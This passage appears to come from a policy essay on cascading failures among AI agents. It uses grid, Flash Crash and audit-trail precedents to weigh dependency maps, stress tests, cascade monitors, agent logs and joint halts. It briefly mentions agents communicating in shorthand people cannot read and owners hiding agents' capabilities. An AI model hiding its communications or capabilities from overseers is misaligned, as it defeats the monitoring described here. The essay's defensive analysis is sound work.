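The repair took much longer than the calculation. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, a German forum of grid engineers, proposed changing about 315,000 solar systems at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Technicians had to visit most of them and could manage 8,500 to 11,000 a month. After the change, some systems would reduce their output gradually as the grid's frequency rose. Others would still switch off suddenly, but at frequencies that varied by type of inverter, the device that connects the panels to the grid.

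In July 2012 the government ordered grid companies to retrofit the systems by the end of 2014. Electricity customers paid for the work, and owners who didn't cooperate could lose their subsidy. By then the estimate had grown to about 400,000 systems, but even at 11,000 a month, the companies would have retrofitted only 319,000 in the 29 months available. *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations* (pv magazine, 2014), published four months before the deadline, attributed delays to the number of companies and owners involved. Clean Energy Wire reports that inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output in stages since 2018, and that this has already helped to steady the frequency on some occasions.

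### Mapping what agents share

A similar inspection of AI agents would start by mapping the models, tools and cloud suppliers they use. For each one, engineers would estimate how much activity would stop or move if it failed, and how much of that the alternatives could absorb. Suppose 60% of the agents that book travel run on one model, and the suppliers of other models have room for only a third of those agents. If that model fails, either 40% of all booking agents stop working or the other suppliers face three times the extra load they can handle, the same ratio as 9 GW to 3 GW.

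No single organisation has all the data for such a map. Model and cloud companies know their customers. Each company that uses agents knows its direct suppliers but may not know what those suppliers depend on. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, no company can observe how far other companies' agents rely on the same models. A regulator or industry body would have to collect the information, and companies may regard some of it as a trade secret. With such a map, companies would have weeks or months to arrange a second supplier, stagger their updates or vary the thresholds at which their agents act.

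The map would still not show how the agents behave. An inverter's threshold was a number in a rule, but nobody writes down the price difference at which a language model will switch suppliers. Companies could measure such thresholds in a joint stress test by putting copies of their agents into a simulated market, then cutting off a supplier, publishing a false price or doubling the load. They would record how many agents made the same move, how quickly they made it, and whether the market recovered.

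Tests of a group of agents go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, then six months later competes with dozens for scarce places. Companies would also need to repeat the tests after every major model update, since an update alone can change what agents buy. Even current tests can only show that a group of agents could cause a failure. They can't rule one out, especially if some owners have a reason to hide what their agents can do.

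Engineers also have to decide what to simulate. Darius and colleagues write detailed scenarios to identify possible failures in advance, which takes much less work than building a test for each one. They say research on such failures is only beginning, so their list is a source of hypotheses to test and is probably incomplete.

### Signs that a cascade has started

During a cascade, some signals are more useful than a general measure of how busy the system is. The times in this table are rough estimates based on the failures and experiments described so far.

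| Signal | What to measure | Who has the data | Time to act | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue age | How long the oldest request has waited | The service that receives the requests | Seconds to minutes | Discard expired requests and admit fewer new ones |
| Retry share | Repeated requests as a share of the total | The same service, if agents label their retries | Minutes | Answer original requests first and make agents wait longer |
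| Repeated reversals | How often a price or setting changes back | The platform where the changes happen | A few reversals | Freeze it until a person decides |
| Concentration of traffic | The busiest supplier's share of requests | A marketplace or payment company | Minutes to days | Show agents how much room each supplier has |
| Correlation of actions | How far total activity swings, compared with independent agents | A platform that serves many owners' agents | Seconds to days | Delay some actions by random amounts |

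Queue age shows whether work is still useful. If requests expire after 120 seconds, as in the illustration of AWS's lease backlog, an alarm at 60 seconds gives engineers a minute to limit new requests. Measuring processing speed would give no warning, because the system runs at full speed whether or not anyone is still waiting for its answers.

The share of requests that are retries helps show whether a server is busy because it has more customers or because customers are repeating their requests. A server that receives 1,400 requests a second may have twice as many customers as usual, or it may have 700 customers who are each asking twice. Adding capacity suits the first case, while the second mainly calls for reducing retries.

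Correlation among agents is much easier to detect in their combined activity than by comparing individual agents. If 10,000 agents each buy or sell one share per round, a correlation of 0.01 is very hard to detect by watching only two of them. But it makes the typical gap between total buys and sells ten times as large as it would be if the agents acted independently, and a platform that sees the total would usually notice that within five rounds.

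A high correlation between agents' actions isn't always a fault. If a supplier goes bankrupt, all its customers' agents should leave. One owner may also run hundreds of accounts, so a single decision can look like many. The platform has to check what the agents are reacting to and whether the market can absorb their actions. Service operators can act on queue age and retry share more easily, because they control the queue they are measuring.

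### The dispute over a warning before the Flash Crash

Ideally, a monitor would give a warning before a cascade began. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argued that a measure called VPIN (Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading) had given such a warning in May 2010. VPIN estimates how one-sided trading has become. Firms that post offers to buy and sell tend to lose money when the traders on one side are better informed, and may eventually withdraw their offers.

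To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume, such as 40,000 E-mini contracts, about a fiftieth of a day's trading. In the early version, every contract traded in a minute counts as a purchase if the price rose during that minute and as a sale if it fell. A bucket with 28,000 purchases and 12,000 sales has an imbalance of 16,000 out of 40,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets.

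Easley and colleagues found that VPIN rose in the days and hours before the crash. They wrote that it reached its highest level on record by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund company started selling. They proposed a contract based on VPIN, so that firms could track the risk and insure themselves against it instead of leaving the market.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from a full record of E-mini trades from January 2008 to July 2010. On the day of the crash, VPIN rose from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the fall. But it had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days (4.3% of the total), so an alarm set at that level would have given a false warning about once a month before the crash. VPIN reached its highest value only after the crash.

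Andersen and Bondarenko also argued that VPIN rises when trading is heavy, whether or not it is one-sided. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall each minute. If a bucket takes ten equally busy minutes to fill, the purchases and sales partly cancel out, and the average imbalance is about 0.25. If it takes only two minutes, they cancel out less, and the average is 0.5. VPIN has doubled although neither buyers nor sellers have become stronger. When they grouped trades by volume instead of by minute, higher readings were associated with calmer prices, the reverse of the original finding.

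Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. By then they had adopted a different way of separating purchases from sales. But Andersen and Bondarenko had also tested a version of that method, and found that VPIN calculated this way had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

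Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, reported that VPIN did not help predict price swings once they accounted for current trading volume and volatility. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* checked the newer method against more accurate records of who was buying and selling, and found it less accurate than a standard rule based on price changes.

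The critics have the stronger case on whether VPIN would have worked as an alarm. Some of the 26 earlier readings may have come when the market was fragile but nothing triggered a crash, so they were not necessarily mistakes. But an exchange could not have stopped trading every month because of such readings. A new measure of AI agents' activity should also be tested on whether it predicts trouble better than simple counts of requests and errors.

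### Slower recovery as a warning

Another possible warning is critical slowing down. As a system's loop gain approaches 1, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In a simple model of this, each disturbance shrinks to a fixed fraction of its size every round, while new random disturbances of the same average size keep arriving.

| Fraction left after each round | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Typical swing, compared with no carry-over |
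|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | about 7 | 2.3 times |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 7.1 times |

A monitor could therefore look for swings that grow larger and last longer while the system still works. In the market with two suppliers and eager shopping agents, the price gap would change direction every round, and it would shrink more slowly as the agents became more eager.

This method works only if the system approaches the danger point slowly enough to be observed. Distinguishing a fraction of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes roughly 150 readings. At one reading a minute, that is two and a half hours, which is longer than the route leak of June 2019 lasted.

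The method can fail completely when the trigger is abrupt. The fault in Google Cloud's software had no effect until the policy with blank fields arrived, so recovery did not slow beforehand. A server that recovers easily from small surges can still get stuck after a large one. Germany's grid could have recovered normally from every disturbance that stayed below 50.2 Hz, and measuring those recoveries would have given no sign of the 9 GW that would disappear at the threshold, which is why the inspection was so valuable.

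### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform checks for cascades once an hour and has one serious cascade a year. The monitor detects 90% of cascades and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other hours.

- **False alarms:** 8,759 hours × 1% = about 88 a year.
- **True alarms:** 1 hour × 90% = 0.9 a year.
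- **Chance that an alarm is real:** 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 87.6) = about 1%.

Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a cascade would do at least 98 times as much harm as the response, assuming the response would fully prevent that harm. Slowing new requests for two minutes might meet that threshold, but shutting down a payment network for an hour probably would not.

Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms. If the second signal is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 0.9 a year and almost half of all alarms are real, while the platform still catches 81% of cascades. In practice the errors would often coincide, because an ordinary rush of customers can raise both queue age and retries. A sensible monitor would apply a mild limit when one signal appears and call a person when several persist.

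### Reconstructing what happened

After the Flash Crash, regulators' staffs took nearly five months to publish their account. In *A Step in the Right Direction*, Thomases describes dozens of regulators working through separate records that did not match and were sometimes wrong or inaccessible. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record that follows orders for US shares and options from one firm or exchange to the next.

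This has cost far more than the SEC expected. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the original estimate for running the central database was $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, which the operators later cut to $188 million. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. Cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, or about 88 cents per million events, so the expense comes mainly from the number of records.

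The audit trail is also too slow to stop a crash. Regulators receive the final linked records at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after a trade, whereas the Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes. The trail covers shares and options, so it would have made the share-market half of the 2010 investigation much easier, but it does not cover the E-mini futures that the fund company sold.

On 20 November, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that 29 exchanges and associations now share responsibility for the system, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

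Privacy has also caused conflict. An industry group called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and the SEC has stopped collecting customers' names, addresses and dates of birth. A record of AI agents' actions could be even more sensitive, because it might contain private messages, medical details or company plans.

### Identifying agents and recording their actions

Investigators can't trace a cascade among agents unless they know which agent did what. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the technical standards for agent identifiers were mature, but no widely trusted organisation issued them. A company can attach an identifier to its agents' web requests, for example through Web Bot Auth, which lets websites check who operates an automated visitor. Commercial platforms can also issue identifiers to their own agents. People who run agents on their own computers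 have no comparable issuer, and nobody can make them use one.

Payments are further ahead. Mastercard's service for agents lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent made the purchase. This works because the payment network sets rules for everyone who uses it, and the open internet has no equivalent.

Cancelling an identifier is also difficult without a central authority, because nobody can notify everyone who might check it. Current systems avoid this problem by making identifiers expire quickly, but this works poorly for agents that run for months. If one owner can register unlimited identifiers, a thousand identifiers don't prove that a thousand independent agents exist. Reid and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a verified person or organisation, which would help investigators but make anonymous use harder.

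Logs become useful evidence once investigators can connect each entry to a particular agent. A digital signature can show who made an entry and whether anyone has since altered it, but not whether the entry is true or whether the agent gave its real reason for an action.

Logs could also record which message or event led to each action, which would avoid the problem power engineers face when they have to infer causes from timing. Suppose one agent stops using a supplier and 199 others follow within the hour. From timing alone, 199 of the 200 departures appear to follow from earlier ones, so R would seem to be almost 1. If the logs show that 170 agents reacted to the supplier's outage notice and only 30 reacted to another agent, R is 0.15. The remedy would then be to deal with the outage rather than separate the agents. Logs would help less when agents react to a price, because many agents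 may have moved it.

Incident reporting is even weaker. Reid and colleagues found that companies tend to discover problems internally and not share them. They suggest that companies warn each other about patterns they have seen. These reports should include the shocks that systems absorbed, because otherwise nobody can estimate how often a disturbance becomes a cascade.

### Who would monitor everyone, and who could stop them

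Tomašev and co-authors propose mapping which agents influence which others and looking for places where influence or capability is concentrated. A marketplace's operator could do this for the agents that trade there, since it sees every interaction, and it can also suspend accounts. Reid and colleagues point out that no platform sits between agents on the open internet, so nobody has the data or the job of analysing it.

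Companies could pool data voluntarily, as networks do when they send their routes to public collectors. To limit the loss of privacy, each could share only totals, such as requests, retries and actions per model, rather than messages. Totals would be enough to detect a surge, even if agents began to communicate in shorthand that people couldn't read. But they would not show which agents had influenced which others, and the companies with the riskiest agents might not take part. Reid and colleagues describe these methods as early-stage. The monitor would also have to run separately from the services it watches. In the June 2025 outage, some Google Cloud customers lost their monitoring along with their other services.

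Stopping a cascade that crosses several platforms is harder than seeing it. Each platform can already pause its own service, and markets have long used circuit breakers. But Reid and colleagues say that no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on a joint halt. The legal protection for an operator that interrupted other people's business is also unclear. That uncertainty would matter because, with about 98 false alarms for every real one, most halts would harm customers without preventing anything.

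Separate halts could also spread the failure. Suppose five platforms each handle 20 requests a second and have capacity for 25. If one halts and its agents move evenly to the others, those four reach full capacity. If two halt, the other three each receive about 33 requests, and they halt too if they have automatic rules to do so when overloaded.

Halting all five at once would prevent this, but it would also stop agents that were doing essential work or repairing the fault. When the platforms reopened, the agents might all return together, like the programs that overloaded Google's database when they restarted. A joint halt would therefore need exemptions for essential services and a staggered restart, and operators would need to test both beforehand.

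Gradual limits look safer in most cases. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies cap how fast each agent can act, how much it can spend and how often it can use a tool. But if every agent stops completely at the same cap, this recreates the problem of the German solar panels, whose automatic cut-off was a safety measure. Agents could instead slow down in stages, at thresholds that differ between agents. Companies can build this into their own agents now, without waiting for a central monitor or a change in the law.
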